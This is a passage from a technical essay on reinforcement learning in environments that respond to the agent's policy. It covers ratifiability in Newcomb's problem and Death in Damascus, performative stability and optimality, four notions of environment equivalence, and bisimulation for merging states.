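Softmax learners can mix actions, and in experiments they often find the right proportions. Bell and colleagues tested them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability x, the expected reward is 10x for staying and 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x for fleeing. Both equal about 6.67 when x = 2/3. The average reward, 20x − 15x², also peaks at 2/3, so the ratifiable policy is optimal. Because the answer isn't 1/2, the experimenters could distinguish a learner that had found it from one whose high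 temperature still made it choose evenly.

The temperature after n rounds was n^(−c), so a larger exponent c means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues recorded how often the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 iterations, a threshold between the 5 that a committed traveller to Aleppo gets and the 6.67 of the mix. They ran 20,000 trials for each value of c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learners converged reliably when they cooled slowly enough. The plot of this frequency against c has a kink at c = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues don't think is an artefact. The kink is probably there because the random error in an average of n rewards also shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, chance differences between the estimates can make the learner settle on one city before it has measured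 either accurately.

No cooling schedule helps in the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues designed to defeat softmax learners. It has three actions in a cycle, and the expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − 1/4)(π(2) − 1/4)(π(3) − 1/4)

where the long second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The even mix is the only strongly ratifiable policy, with each action worth about 2.03. Now suppose the learner drifts to probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The rewards become about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the action that was slightly too common is now the best one, and the learner takes it even more. Meanwhile, cooling makes the policy more and more sensitive to small differences in the table. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring, with the same learning rate for every action, fails to converge with probability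 1.

The same is conjectured to happen in a much more natural problem, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent draws from the agent's own policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Five simulated runs of a softmax learner fit the conjecture, but there is no proof.

A calculation near the even mix makes the conjecture plausible. If the probability of rock rises by a small δ and the probabilities of paper and scissors each fall by δ/2, the value of paper rises by 6δ and the value of scissors falls by 10.5δ. The value of rock also rises, by 4.5δ, because rock is now less likely to lose to paper. The learner therefore has no reason to return to the even mix.

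In this game, failing to converge is an advantage. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy, but it is also the worst possible one, averaging −3 per round. A player who always chooses rock draws every round and averages 0. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 takes its highest-valued action 99% of the time, so it averages about −0.09 per round whichever action that is. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, the highest-valued action keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals.

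A learner might never settle on a policy and still take each action a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues establish three limits on these shares for learners that become nearly deterministic, in problems with one state:

- **Equal rewards under commitment.** All actions with a positive long-run share must pay the same when the learner is committed to them, because nearly all the data on an action come from the periods when it was the favourite. In Newcomb's problem, commitment to one-boxing pays 10 and commitment to two-boxing pays 5, so no learner of this kind can divide its time between them.
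- **A reason to leave.** If several actions have a positive share, then under commitment to any one of them, some other action must look at least as good. Otherwise the learner could stay with the first one forever.
- **A reason for neglect.** An action may have a share of zero even though the learner keeps trying it. If these trials mostly happen under commitment to the main actions, the neglected action must either look no better than they do in some of those trials, or pay less once the learner commits to it.

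An epsilon-greedy learner in Asymmetric Death in Damascus illustrates the last case. While it is committed to Aleppo, it gets about 5 a night there and 10 on an occasional night in Damascus. When Damascus has the higher average, the learner commits to it, meets Death there and gets 0 each night until the Damascus average drops below 5. There is about one night of 0 for each night of 10, so the share of nights in Damascus goes to zero as exploration fades. The learner never stops switching, and it averages about 5, while the best mix would average 6.67.

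### Stable policies and retraining

Machine learning researchers have studied similar questions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictive models that change the data they are meant to predict, and treats reinforcement learning as one case. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) develops that case into a separate framework, in which deploying a policy π turns the environment into a Markov decision process M(π) whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on π.

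Let V(π, ρ) be the value of acting policy π in an environment that has responded to read policy ρ. The framework has two notions of a good policy:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every policy π′, so that nothing does better in the environment π induces.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′, with each policy judged in its own induced environment.

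In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal.

Expected values are enough to define a notion of equilibrium in the framework of Bell and colleagues, although Mandal and colleagues remark that the framework doesn't lead to one because its environments respond to the policy randomly. Any policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable.

To see why, suppose the environment always reads a strongly ratifiable policy π, which makes it an ordinary Markov decision process. Consider a policy that departs from π for n steps and then returns to it. At the last of these steps, no action is worth more than the ones π takes, so following π there would lose nothing. The same argument applies to each earlier step in turn, so departing for n steps never beats π. A policy that departs forever differs from its n-step version only in the rewards after step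 n, and discounting makes these as small as we like for large n. So no policy beats π in the environment that π induces. The converse holds in the states a stable policy reaches, but the policy can prescribe a bad action in a state it never visits and still be stable.

The usual way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, computes the best policy for that environment and deploys it. If this process stops, it has reached a stable policy. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem finds that two-boxing would pay 15, switches to it, gets 5 and sees no reason to switch back.

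Mandal and colleagues show that the two notions differ even in a very mild example with one state. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − kθ and b gives 1/2 + kθ, where k is a positive number below 1/4. Action b is better whenever θ is above zero, so retraining leads to always taking b, for a reward of 1/2. Taking a a quarter of the time would raise the average reward to 1/2 + k/8.

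Retraining may also never settle on a policy. If the traveller in Damascus plans to stay, Death goes there, so the retrained policy is to flee to Aleppo. Death then goes to Aleppo, so the next policy is to stay in Damascus again.

Mandal and colleagues dampen such cycles by subtracting a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared occupancies. The occupancy of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times they occur together. The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their actions more evenly. In Damascus, each retrained policy then falls on the opposite side of the even mix from the previous one, and 10/λ times as far away. With λ = 20, a traveller who starts by always staying next stays with probability 0.25, then 0.625, then 0.4375, approaching 1/2. With λ below 10, the cycle continues.

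By their theorem, penalised retraining converges if λ is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the occupancies. This condition is very strict. For example, with one state, two actions, γ = 0.9, and rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and shift by at most 0.01 times the shift in occupancies, the theorem requires λ to be above 2,400. The total reward is then at most 10 while the penalty is at least 60,000, so the stable policy of the penalised problem is practically an even mix, whatever the rewards of the two actions.

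In these models, the environment responds at once. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new environment depend on both the previous one and the policy, because a platform's users, for example, adapt gradually when it changes. While they adapt, the learner can observe its current policy in an environment that still largely reflects an earlier policy.

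Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the player's current policy in every round. A long-standing one-boxer who switches to two-boxing averages 13 in the first round, then 11.4, 10.1 and 9.1, falling towards 5. Judged on the first round alone, the switch looks like a clear success. A player who records the whole decline can estimate the effect of the action separately from the effect of the prediction, which isn't possible when the two always change together.

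Rank and colleagues compare retraining every round with delayed retraining, which deploys each policy several times before updating it, and with a new method that also combines data from these deployments. The new method converged significantly faster in their simulations. However, all three methods are designed to find a stable policy. Waiting longer lets the learner estimate more accurately the environment that its current policy induces, but in Newcomb's problem two-boxing still earns more in that environment.

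### Searching for the optimal policy

A learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest average reward among those considered, but they leave open how practical it is to learn these values at scale.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) takes this route. Its algorithm deploys pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, and lets the environment respond to each. It uses the differences in value to estimate which way to change the current policy, then moves it a small step that way. A player who one-boxes half the time would find that one-boxing 60% of the time earns 8 and 40% of the time earns 7, so they would one-box more. If the same player used a table of action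 values, they would one-box less.

The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward equal to λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets within any chosen distance ε of the optimal value, bonus included, after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the bonus is large compared with the environment's response to the policy.

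The last condition can require a bonus so large that it distorts the optimal policy. In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula requires λ to be at least 3.77, and with a bonus that large the optimal policy one-boxes only 52% of the time. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In this problem the total has a single peak for any positive λ, and with λ = 0.05 the peak is at one-boxing 99.9% of the time.

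Chen and Huang also ran a simulation with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action was the probability with which the policy takes it, so policies that concentrated on one action got higher rewards. Both their algorithm and repeated retraining started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there, because under that policy all four actions give a reward of 1/4 and lead to the same future, and the bonus favours an even mix. The new algorithm moved away and reached higher values. Without the bonus, the uniform policy has a value of 5 and a deterministic policy has a value of 20.

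The theorem does not cover this success, because the bonus in the simulation is too small. With a large enough bonus, every policy that no small change improves to first order is optimal. In the simulation, the uniform policy fits that description by symmetry, but it is worth 18.9 with the bonus included, while a policy that takes one action about 92% of the time is worth 20.6. The algorithm can still leave the uniform policy, because each step moves it 1% of the way towards an almost deterministic policy, however small the estimated improvement.

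The search also required 802,000 evaluations, since the algorithm ran for 401 iterations and tried 1,000 pairs of policies in each. A computer can do these evaluations in simulation, and the whole experiment took about 110 minutes, but a car company would have to put each policy on the road and wait for other drivers to get used to it.

### Stability for mixtures of policies

The convergence results for retraining assume that the environment changes smoothly with the policy. Mandal (2026) studies what is possible without that assumption for a learner that draws its policies from a mixture. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average than the mixture in the environments that the drawn policies induce. The mixture's global gap is the largest average gain that a single policy could achieve over it in those environments.

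No single policy is stable against the version of Death who goes to Damascus whenever the traveller is at least 50% likely to stay, but mixtures of policies help. Suppose the traveller draws one of two policies with equal probability, staying with probability 0.5 under one and 0.49 under the other. Death then visits each city half of the time, so any fixed policy would average 5 against those visits. The mixture averages 4.95, so its global gap is 0.05, and bringing the two policies closer together makes the gap as small as we like.

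When the policy also affects transitions between states, Mandal finds that an unconditional guarantee exists only for a weaker notion, local stability. The local gap adds up the possible improvements in each state, weighted by how often the deployed policy visits that state, whereas global stability uses the alternative policy's visits. Mandal's algorithm raises an action's probability according to the action's value and how often the current policy visits the state, then returns an even mixture of all the policies it has deployed. The mixture's local gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T deployments, however abruptly the environment responds. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and total rewards of at most 10, the bound guarantees a local gap of at most 1 after about 35,000 deployments.

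A locally stable mixture can be far from globally stable, as Mandal shows with an example called the survival chain. In its harshest two-stage version, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each stage. In model A, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 always fails, while in model B the reverse is true. The agent gets a reward only if it succeeds at both stages, and the environment adopts whichever model makes the deployed policy less likely to earn that reward.

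If the policy takes action 1 with probability y₁ at the first stage and y₂ at the second, it succeeds with probability y₁y₂ in model A and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in model B. The smaller of these is at most 1/4. In each model, one of the two policies that take the same action at both stages always succeeds and the other always fails, so their success rates average 1/2. Against any mixture, at least one of them therefore succeeds more often by 1/4 or more.

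Local stability does not rule out this gain, because the agent must change its actions at both stages together to get it. Against a mixture of policies very close to even, changing the action at one stage gains almost nothing. Mandal proves that the local gap can be as close to zero as desired while the global gap stays large for every mixture.

If the transition probabilities stay within a total distance of ε_P from a fixed reference, a variant of the algorithm that ignores visiting frequencies approaches global stability, with a global gap of at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so it guarantees very little.

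Mandal also proves a lower bound of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 in the same example, for learners that see only the trajectories of the policies they deploy. Mandal concludes that a floor proportional to ε_P is unavoidable, but the theorem covers only learners with a limited number of trajectories, about 8,300 in a problem with twenty actions. The survival chain sets a limit that holds for any amount of data, but this limit is proportional to ε_P², so it is much lower when ε_P is small.

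### Should a rational policy be ratifiable?

Learners tend towards ratifiable policies because their tables compare actions while holding fixed the policy that the environment reads. That tendency doesn't make the policies rational. Philosophers have debated separately whether rationality requires ratifiability, and according to Bell and colleagues the question is still open.

The argument for requiring ratifiability considers the agent at the moment it acts. By the dominance principle, a one-boxer would do better to take the other box as well, so the policy requires an act that the agent believes is worse than an available alternative. This seems to be a real defect in Death in Damascus. A traveller who decides to stay in Damascus learns from that decision that Death is probably there, which is a strong reason to leave, so the decision undermines itself. The ratifiable policy is also the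 best policy in this problem. Similarly, in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and responds as well as possible, a policy can be ratifiable only if it secures the highest guaranteed payoff.

The case against the requirement is that it can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. It halves the payoff in Newcomb's problem and selects the worst possible policy in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Critics can also object that it relies on a comparison involving payoffs no policy ever earns. For example, two-boxing looks better than one-boxing to a committed one-boxer because it would yield 15, but an agent whose policy is to two-box gets 5.

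A defender can reply that the agent acts after the predictor has finished, so a one-boxer who took both boxes at that point would get 15. The disagreement is therefore about whether the agent can still depart from the policy that the environment has read. The extra 5 is available if it can, but not if a good enough predictor would have predicted the departure too.

Some philosophers avoid the choice by considering how the prediction works. If the predictor simulates the player, players facing the boxes can't be sure that they aren't the simulation, and a simulated player who one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the real box. One-boxing may then be the better act even at the moment of action. This reasoning doesn't apply to a predictor that doesn't use a simulation, such as one that relies on the player's reputation, as other drivers do with the careful car.

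## Four meanings of "the same environment" when the policy matters

Comparing two ordinary environments gives the same result whether we test them under all stochastic policies, only the deterministic ones, or a single policy that explores everything. When the environments respond to the policy, these tests can give different results. Two environments may give every policy the same average reward and still lead the same learning program to opposite choices.

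Most of the examples below have one state and one decision, as Newcomb's problem does, so a history is a single action followed by a reward. An environment μ then assigns probability μ(r | a, π) to each reward r, for every action a and policy π. Under policy π, the history "a, then r" has probability π(a) · μ(r | a, π).

### The four relations and their order

Let μ and ν be two policy-dependent environments with the same actions and the same finite set of possible rewards. They can be the same in any of four senses:

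- **Kernel equivalence:** μ(r | a, π) = ν(r | a, π) for every policy, action and reward, including actions that π never takes. (Probability theorists call a rule of this kind a kernel.)
- **Stochastic history equivalence:** every policy, stochastic or deterministic, gives the same distribution over histories in both.
- **Deterministic history equivalence:** every deterministic policy gives the same distribution over histories in both.
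- **Return equivalence:** every policy, stochastic or deterministic, has the same expected total reward in both.

Kernel equivalence implies stochastic history equivalence, because the factor π(a) comes from the player and the other factor is the same in both environments. Stochastic history equivalence implies deterministic history equivalence, since it covers deterministic policies too. Stochastic history equivalence also implies return equivalence, since expected reward is an average over histories. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither deterministic history equivalence nor return equivalence implies the other.

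One counterexample is Death in Damascus and its ordinary counterpart, in which both cities are fatal. The two agree for every deterministic policy, but a traveller who tosses a coin at the last moment averages 5 in the first and 0 in the second. The opposite counterexample is a machine that always pays 10 and one that pays 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin. Every policy averages 10 on both machines, but their histories differ under every policy.

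### Newcomb's problem and an ordinary bandit

The ordinary environment that matches Newcomb's problem for deterministic policies also satisfies return equivalence. It is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose first lever always pays 10 and whose second always pays 5. Let p be the probability that the player one-boxes in Newcomb's problem or pulls the first lever in the bandit.

| History | Newcomb's problem | Bandit | Newcomb's problem, p = 1/2 | Bandit, p = 1/2 |
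|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action, 10 | p² | p | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First action, 0 | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second action, 15 | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second action, 5 | (1 − p)² | 1 − p | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Newcomb's problem and the bandit have the same expected reward, 5 + 5p, for every p, and they give identical histories when p is 0 or 1. Only a player who mixes can tell them apart, because Newcomb's problem then pays 0 or 15 with probability 2p(1 − p), and the bandit never pays either amount. In Newcomb's problem, a player who tosses a coin sees one of these payoffs in about half the rounds. A learner that takes one of the actions only 1% of the time still sees one about every fifty rounds.

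A learner that estimates action values will also behave differently in the two environments. On the bandit, the first arm is worth 10 and the second 5. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing 5 + 10p, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. The only such policy on the bandit always pulls the first arm, and the only one in Newcomb's problem always two-boxes. So if a learner that satisfies the conditions of Bell and colleagues converges in both environments, it will end up with 10 on the bandit and 5 in Newcomb's problem, even though each policy is worth the same in both.

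The two environments also differ on Bellman's optimality equation, a standard test that requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy. On the bandit, both values are 10. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is worth 10, but two-boxing would be worth 15 to a player with that policy. Bell and colleagues observe that the equation does not hold for Newcomblike decision processes in general.

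Return equivalence does not determine the gap between the values of two actions. The expected reward is p · q₁ + (1 − p) · q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the action values, which can depend on p because the environment responds to the policy. For any number c, adding c(1 − p) to q₁ and subtracting cp from q₂ leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the average, but it adds c to the gap q₁ − q₂. In the bandit, the first action is worth 5 more than the second. Setting c = −10 gives the action values of Newcomb's problem, where the second action is worth 5 more than the first.

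With c = −5, both actions are worth 5 + 5p. This could describe an employer who pays by reputation, giving 10 with probability p and 5 otherwise, whatever the worker does that day. Every policy is strongly ratifiable because neither action is ever better than the other. All three environments have the same returns, but in the first only always taking the first action is ratifiable, in the second only always taking the second action is, and in the third every policy is.

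Value equivalence is a well-studied notion, similar to return equivalence, that applies to ordinary environments. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that models an agent learns for planning need to be distinguished only with respect to the policies and functions they will be used with. A function here assigns a provisional value to each state. The Bellman update for a policy replaces that value with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted provisional value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of policy and function. This is useful in practice because a small model can ignore details that don't affect the task, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites results in which models learned this way outperformed conventional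 ones of the same capacity.

Smaller sets of policies and functions let more models count as equivalent. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) reports a theorem by Grimm and colleagues that only the true model of an ordinary environment is value equivalent to it for all policies and all functions. The bandit shows that this fails once the environment can respond to the policy. With only one state, the Bellman update of a provisional value v is 5 + 5p + γv in both Newcomb's problem and the bandit, whatever p and v are. Two different models of an ordinary environment can't match in this way, because always taking an action reveals the action's value under every policy. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing reveals only the value of one-boxing for an agent that always one-boxes.

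Some formal treatments consider only deterministic policies. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function that takes a deterministic policy and the observations so far, and returns a distribution over the next observation. This definition doesn't cover a player who two-boxes after the predictor has foreseen one-boxing, so the essay assigns no loss to an outcome of $1,001,000, which can't occur with a perfect predictor. Kernel equivalence can't be stated in these terms, so deterministic history equivalence is the strictest comparison available.

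That comparison is also enough for players who pick a deterministic policy at random in advance, as long as the environment responds to the policy they picked. Their distribution over histories is then the average of the distributions that the possible policies produce, weighted by how likely each policy is to be picked.

### A difference that no history reveals

Stochastic history equivalence rules out the bandit, but it can still hold between environments that differ in a way that matters. For example, we can change a single entry in Newcomb's problem so that one-boxing would pay 20 instead of 0 if the predictor has read a policy that never one-boxes.

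No policy can reveal the change, because a player with p above zero doesn't trigger it, and a player with p = 0 triggers it but never takes the action whose payoff changed. The original and modified problems therefore satisfy stochastic history equivalence, and so the two weaker relations, but not kernel equivalence.

The modified problem has no strongly ratifiable policy. If p is above zero, the player sometimes one-boxes although two-boxing is worth 5 more. If p is zero, two-boxing is worth 5, but one-boxing would be worth 20. The original problem has exactly one strongly ratifiable policy, and the change removes it without altering any history a player could see.

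Learning programs nevertheless behave identically in the two problems. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades keeps p slightly above zero, so it finds that one-boxing pays almost nothing and converges to two-boxing in both. The theorem that learners converge only to strongly ratifiable policies does not apply here, because it assumes that estimates are accurate in the limit. The learner's estimate for one-boxing approaches 0, but the value of one-boxing at the limit is 20.

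Anyone who uses the concept of ratifiability needs the payoff entries that nobody can observe, because ratifiability depends on what an action would be worth to an agent whose policy excludes it. One might object that such entries are not facts about the environment, and that the two problems are really one problem with two descriptions. No possible experience counts against that view for a player whose actions always come from the policy that the predictor has read. But the entries could become observable if the acting policy differed from the read policy, for example if someone pushed the player's hand towards the opaque box after the predictor had finished. Such a push would test one column of the payoff table while holding the read policy fixed.

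We can also describe kernel equivalence by holding the read policy fixed. In problems with one state, two environments are kernel equivalent exactly when, for every read policy, the ordinary environments they induce are the same under the standard test. For each read policy, one exploring acting policy would be enough to check this.

### Continuity closes the gap

The modified problem depends on a jump in the value of one-boxing, which falls towards 0 as p falls towards zero but is 20 when p is zero. Without such jumps, stochastic history equivalence implies kernel equivalence for any two one-state environments, provided both respond continuously to the policy.

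To prove this, take any policy π, action a and reward r. Stochastic history equivalence gives

π(a) · μ(r | a, π) = π(a) · ν(r | a, π)

If π(a) is positive, dividing by it gives the result. If π(a) is zero, the equation reads 0 = 0 and is no help, so let u be the policy that chooses evenly among all actions and define

πₙ = (1 − 1/n) · π + (1/n) · u

Each πₙ has full support, so we can divide by πₙ(a) to get μ(r | a, πₙ) = ν(r | a, πₙ). As n grows, πₙ approaches π. By continuity, the left side approaches μ(r | a, π) and the right side approaches ν(r | a, π), so these limits are equal.

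The proof uses only policies with full support, because they come arbitrarily close to every other policy. Two continuous environments that agree on all full-support policies therefore agree on every policy. With several states, the same argument covers every state that the policies πₙ reach, but two environments can still differ in a state that no policy reaches. Continuity doesn't make the two weaker relations imply kernel equivalence, since Newcomb's problem and the bandit are both continuous but not kernel equivalent.

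A predictor that samples shows how continuity exposes the hidden entry. Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 independent copies of the player and offers 20 for one-boxing if none of them one-boxes. Otherwise it acts as in the original problem. If a player one-boxes once in ten thousand rounds, all 1,000 copies will two-box about 90% of the time, so the predictor usually can't tell this player from one who never one-boxes. Some players who do one-box will therefore get the offer. A player who one-boxes once in a thousand rounds will find 20 in about 37% of the rounds in which they one-box, so the change appears in the histories.

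The sampling also restores a ratifiable policy, since every continuous Newcomblike decision process has one. The offer is open with probability w = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, so one-boxing is worth 20w + 10p(1 − w), while two-boxing is worth 5 + 10p. These are equal when p is about 0.0014, which makes w close to 1/4. A player with this policy averages about 5.01.

### Why one exploring policy no longer suffices

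The full-support policies have to be considered as a class, because a single one shows, for every action, only how the environment responds to that policy. For example, the coin-tossing player in Newcomb's problem would get the same distribution over histories on a bandit whose first arm pays 0 or 10 and whose second arm pays 5 or 15, with equal probability in each case. But always choosing the first action is the best policy in Newcomb's problem and the worst on this bandit.

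The same construction works for any policy-dependent environment and any exploring policy. The policy induces an ordinary environment that is indistinguishable from the original under that policy.

Even an infinite family of exploring policies may fail to reveal a difference between two environments. In the example behind Mandal's lower bound, one of K actions is special. Every other action succeeds half of the time. The special action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε if the policy chooses it less than half of the time, and 1/2 − ε otherwise. With twenty actions and ε = 1/4, a player who chooses evenly will find that the special action succeeds 75% of the time. If the player then always chooses it, it will succeed 25% of the time. Every policy that chooses the special action less than half of the time would get the same results in an ordinary environment where that action always succeeds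 75% of the time.

Mandal builds this limitation into the rules for the learner, which can observe the environment a policy would induce only by deploying that policy. Two exploring policies, one on each side of the threshold, would reveal everything about this particular environment, but only if the learner knew the environment had this form.

If an environment's responses can change only so much when the policy changes, a finite number of tests can show that two environments are similar under every policy. Suppose there are two actions, the policy takes the first with probability p, and no response probability changes by more than p does. Newcomb's problem is an example, with p as the probability of one-boxing, because the opaque box is full with probability p. Every policy is within 0.05 of one of the ten policies p = 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. If two such environments agree on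 all ten, their response probabilities differ by at most 0.1 under any other policy, because each changes by at most 0.05 from its value at the nearest tested policy. The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of states. If the responses depend on a separate probability in each of six states, a grid with the same spacing requires a million test policies.

Whether one exploring policy is enough therefore depends on what the environment responds to, which isn't always obvious. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast. In one of their examples, a lender charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which makes default more likely. Each borrower's outcome depends on their features and the prediction about them, and the rule that produced the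 prediction affects the outcome only through that prediction.

If the prediction counts as an action, this is an ordinary environment, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reach a conclusion in line with the full-support result. A lender that has used only one deterministic rule can't in general work out the effect of its predictions. Suppose the rule predicts a loss equal to a borrower's risk score x, and the actual loss is always 2x. The loss might be 2x regardless of the prediction, or it might be x plus the prediction. Both fit the old data, but a new rule that always predicts 0 would lead to losses of 2x in the first case and x in the second. Randomizing the predictions would distinguish the two cases, because the lender could then compare borrowers who have the same score but received different predictions.

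Even without randomness, a smoothness assumption can fill in combinations that the data never contain, much as continuity did for actions that a policy never takes. If the lender uses only a few risk grades, and the outcome would otherwise vary smoothly with the borrower's features, then a jump in outcomes at the boundary between grades must come from the grade.

But borrowers may also react to the lender's rule as a whole, for instance by taking bigger risks once they know it is lenient with everyone. In that case, random variation within one rule can't show how they would behave under a stricter one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues exclude such cases from their model, which they present as covering one important class of performative problems, not all of them.

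### What each relation preserves

The table shows what two environments must have in common under each relation, for problems with one state. A learner in these problems may change its policy after every round.

| Relation | Best policies | Strongly ratifiable policies | A learner's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel equivalence | Same | Same | Same |
| Stochastic history equivalence | Same | Same if both environments are continuous | Same |
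| Deterministic history equivalence | Same among deterministic policies | May differ | Same if the learner never randomises |
| Return equivalence | Same | May differ | Same average reward for each policy |

The result for learners under stochastic history equivalence follows by induction on rounds. A program starts with the same policy in both environments, so its first action and reward have the same distribution in both. Its second policy depends only on these, so its second action and reward also have the same distribution, and so on. Two environments that are equivalent in this sense can differ in which policies are strongly ratifiable, as in the modified Newcomb's problem, but no program will ever behave differently because of this. The weakly ratifiable policies are the same in both environments, because weak ratifiability compares only actions that the policy takes.

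Under deterministic history equivalence, whether a learner finds the best policy in both environments can depend on whether it explores. Suppose a learner always takes the action with the higher estimate, starts with an estimate of 20 for both actions, and replaces each estimate with the average reward once it has tried the action. It tries one-boxing and gets 10, tries two-boxing and gets 5, then one-boxes in every later round. Its policy is deterministic in every round, so it gets the same data in Newcomb's problem as on the bandit with rewards of 10 and 5, and it finds the best policy in both. Adding a little exploration that fades but never stops would lead it away from the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but not on the bandit.

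Return equivalence is enough for comparing whole policies by their average reward, as Chen and Huang's search algorithm does. With exact averages, such a search would go the same way in Newcomb's problem and on the bandit. But two environments with equal returns from one starting state may have different best policies from another. Bell and colleagues note that in a Newcomblike decision process with several states, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy depends on where the agent starts.

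Having several states also complicates the result for learners, because a learner may change its policy in the middle of a run. Suppose an agent in a lobby can enter a room or walk away. In the first environment, the room gives a reward of 0 if the environment has read a policy that never enters, and 1 otherwise. In the second, the room always gives 1. The two environments behave identically under any fixed policy, since a policy that never enters never leads to the room. But a learner that enters the room and then, while inside, switches to a policy of never entering will get 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Stochastic history equivalence guarantees a learner the same data in both environments only if it changes its policy only between runs, or if every policy it uses has full support.

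## Merging states when the environment reads the policy

A Markov decision process often has states that differ in ways an agent can ignore. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives the example of a grid in which an agent looks for the shortest path to certain cells. If we add an exact copy of the grid and let each move land on either layer with equal probability, the number of states doubles but the planning problem stays the same, so a planner should merge each cell with its copy.

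Merging requires a test that compares states within one environment rather than whole environments. For ordinary processes, a relation called bisimulation provides this test and guarantees that merging loses no value. When the environment responds to the policy, two states can pass the test for every policy the environment might read, and merging them can still lose all the value.

### Bisimulation in ordinary processes

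Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes*, adapted bisimulation from the theory of concurrent processes. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- r(s, a) = r(t, a), where r is the expected reward
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C

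The two states must lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, but not necessarily to the same next states. States are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), they are called bisimilar because the processes can simulate each other, so anything an agent can do in one it can also do in the other.

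*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the largest possible groups of states by splitting. The algorithm starts by grouping states with the same rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, and stops when no group needs splitting. In one of the paper's examples, three yes-or-no variables X, Y and Z give eight states, and the reward is 1 when X is true. The chance that X will be true next depends on Y, but only when X is false. The algorithm therefore splits the states where X is false according to Y and leaves the others together. It ends with three groups, and the reduced model no longer includes Z.

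Merging bisimilar states preserves the best achievable value because each action has the same value in all of them. Suppose first that the process stops after n steps. With no steps left, every state has value 0. With n steps left, an action's value is its expected reward plus γ times the average value of the next state with n − 1 steps left. If bisimilar states have the same value with n − 1 steps left, this average depends only on the probability of moving into each group. Bisimilar states s and t have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group, so each action has the same value in both. The two states therefore have the same best actions and the same value. By induction this holds for every n, and discounting extends it to a process that never stops.

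Some optimal policy therefore acts the same way throughout each group, so a merged model with one state per group can express it. A result in Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* implies that any policy for the merged model has exactly the same value in the original. The merged model can't express policies that act differently in two states of the same group, but in an ordinary process none of these has a higher value than the best policy the merged model can express.

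### States that no player could tell apart

Bisimulation can separate two states even if no policy could tell them apart. Suppose a player sees rewards but not states. One process starts in s and moves to u or v with equal probability. Another starts in s′ and always moves to w. The player then presses A or B once, with these expected rewards:

| State | Press A | Press B | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
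| u | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

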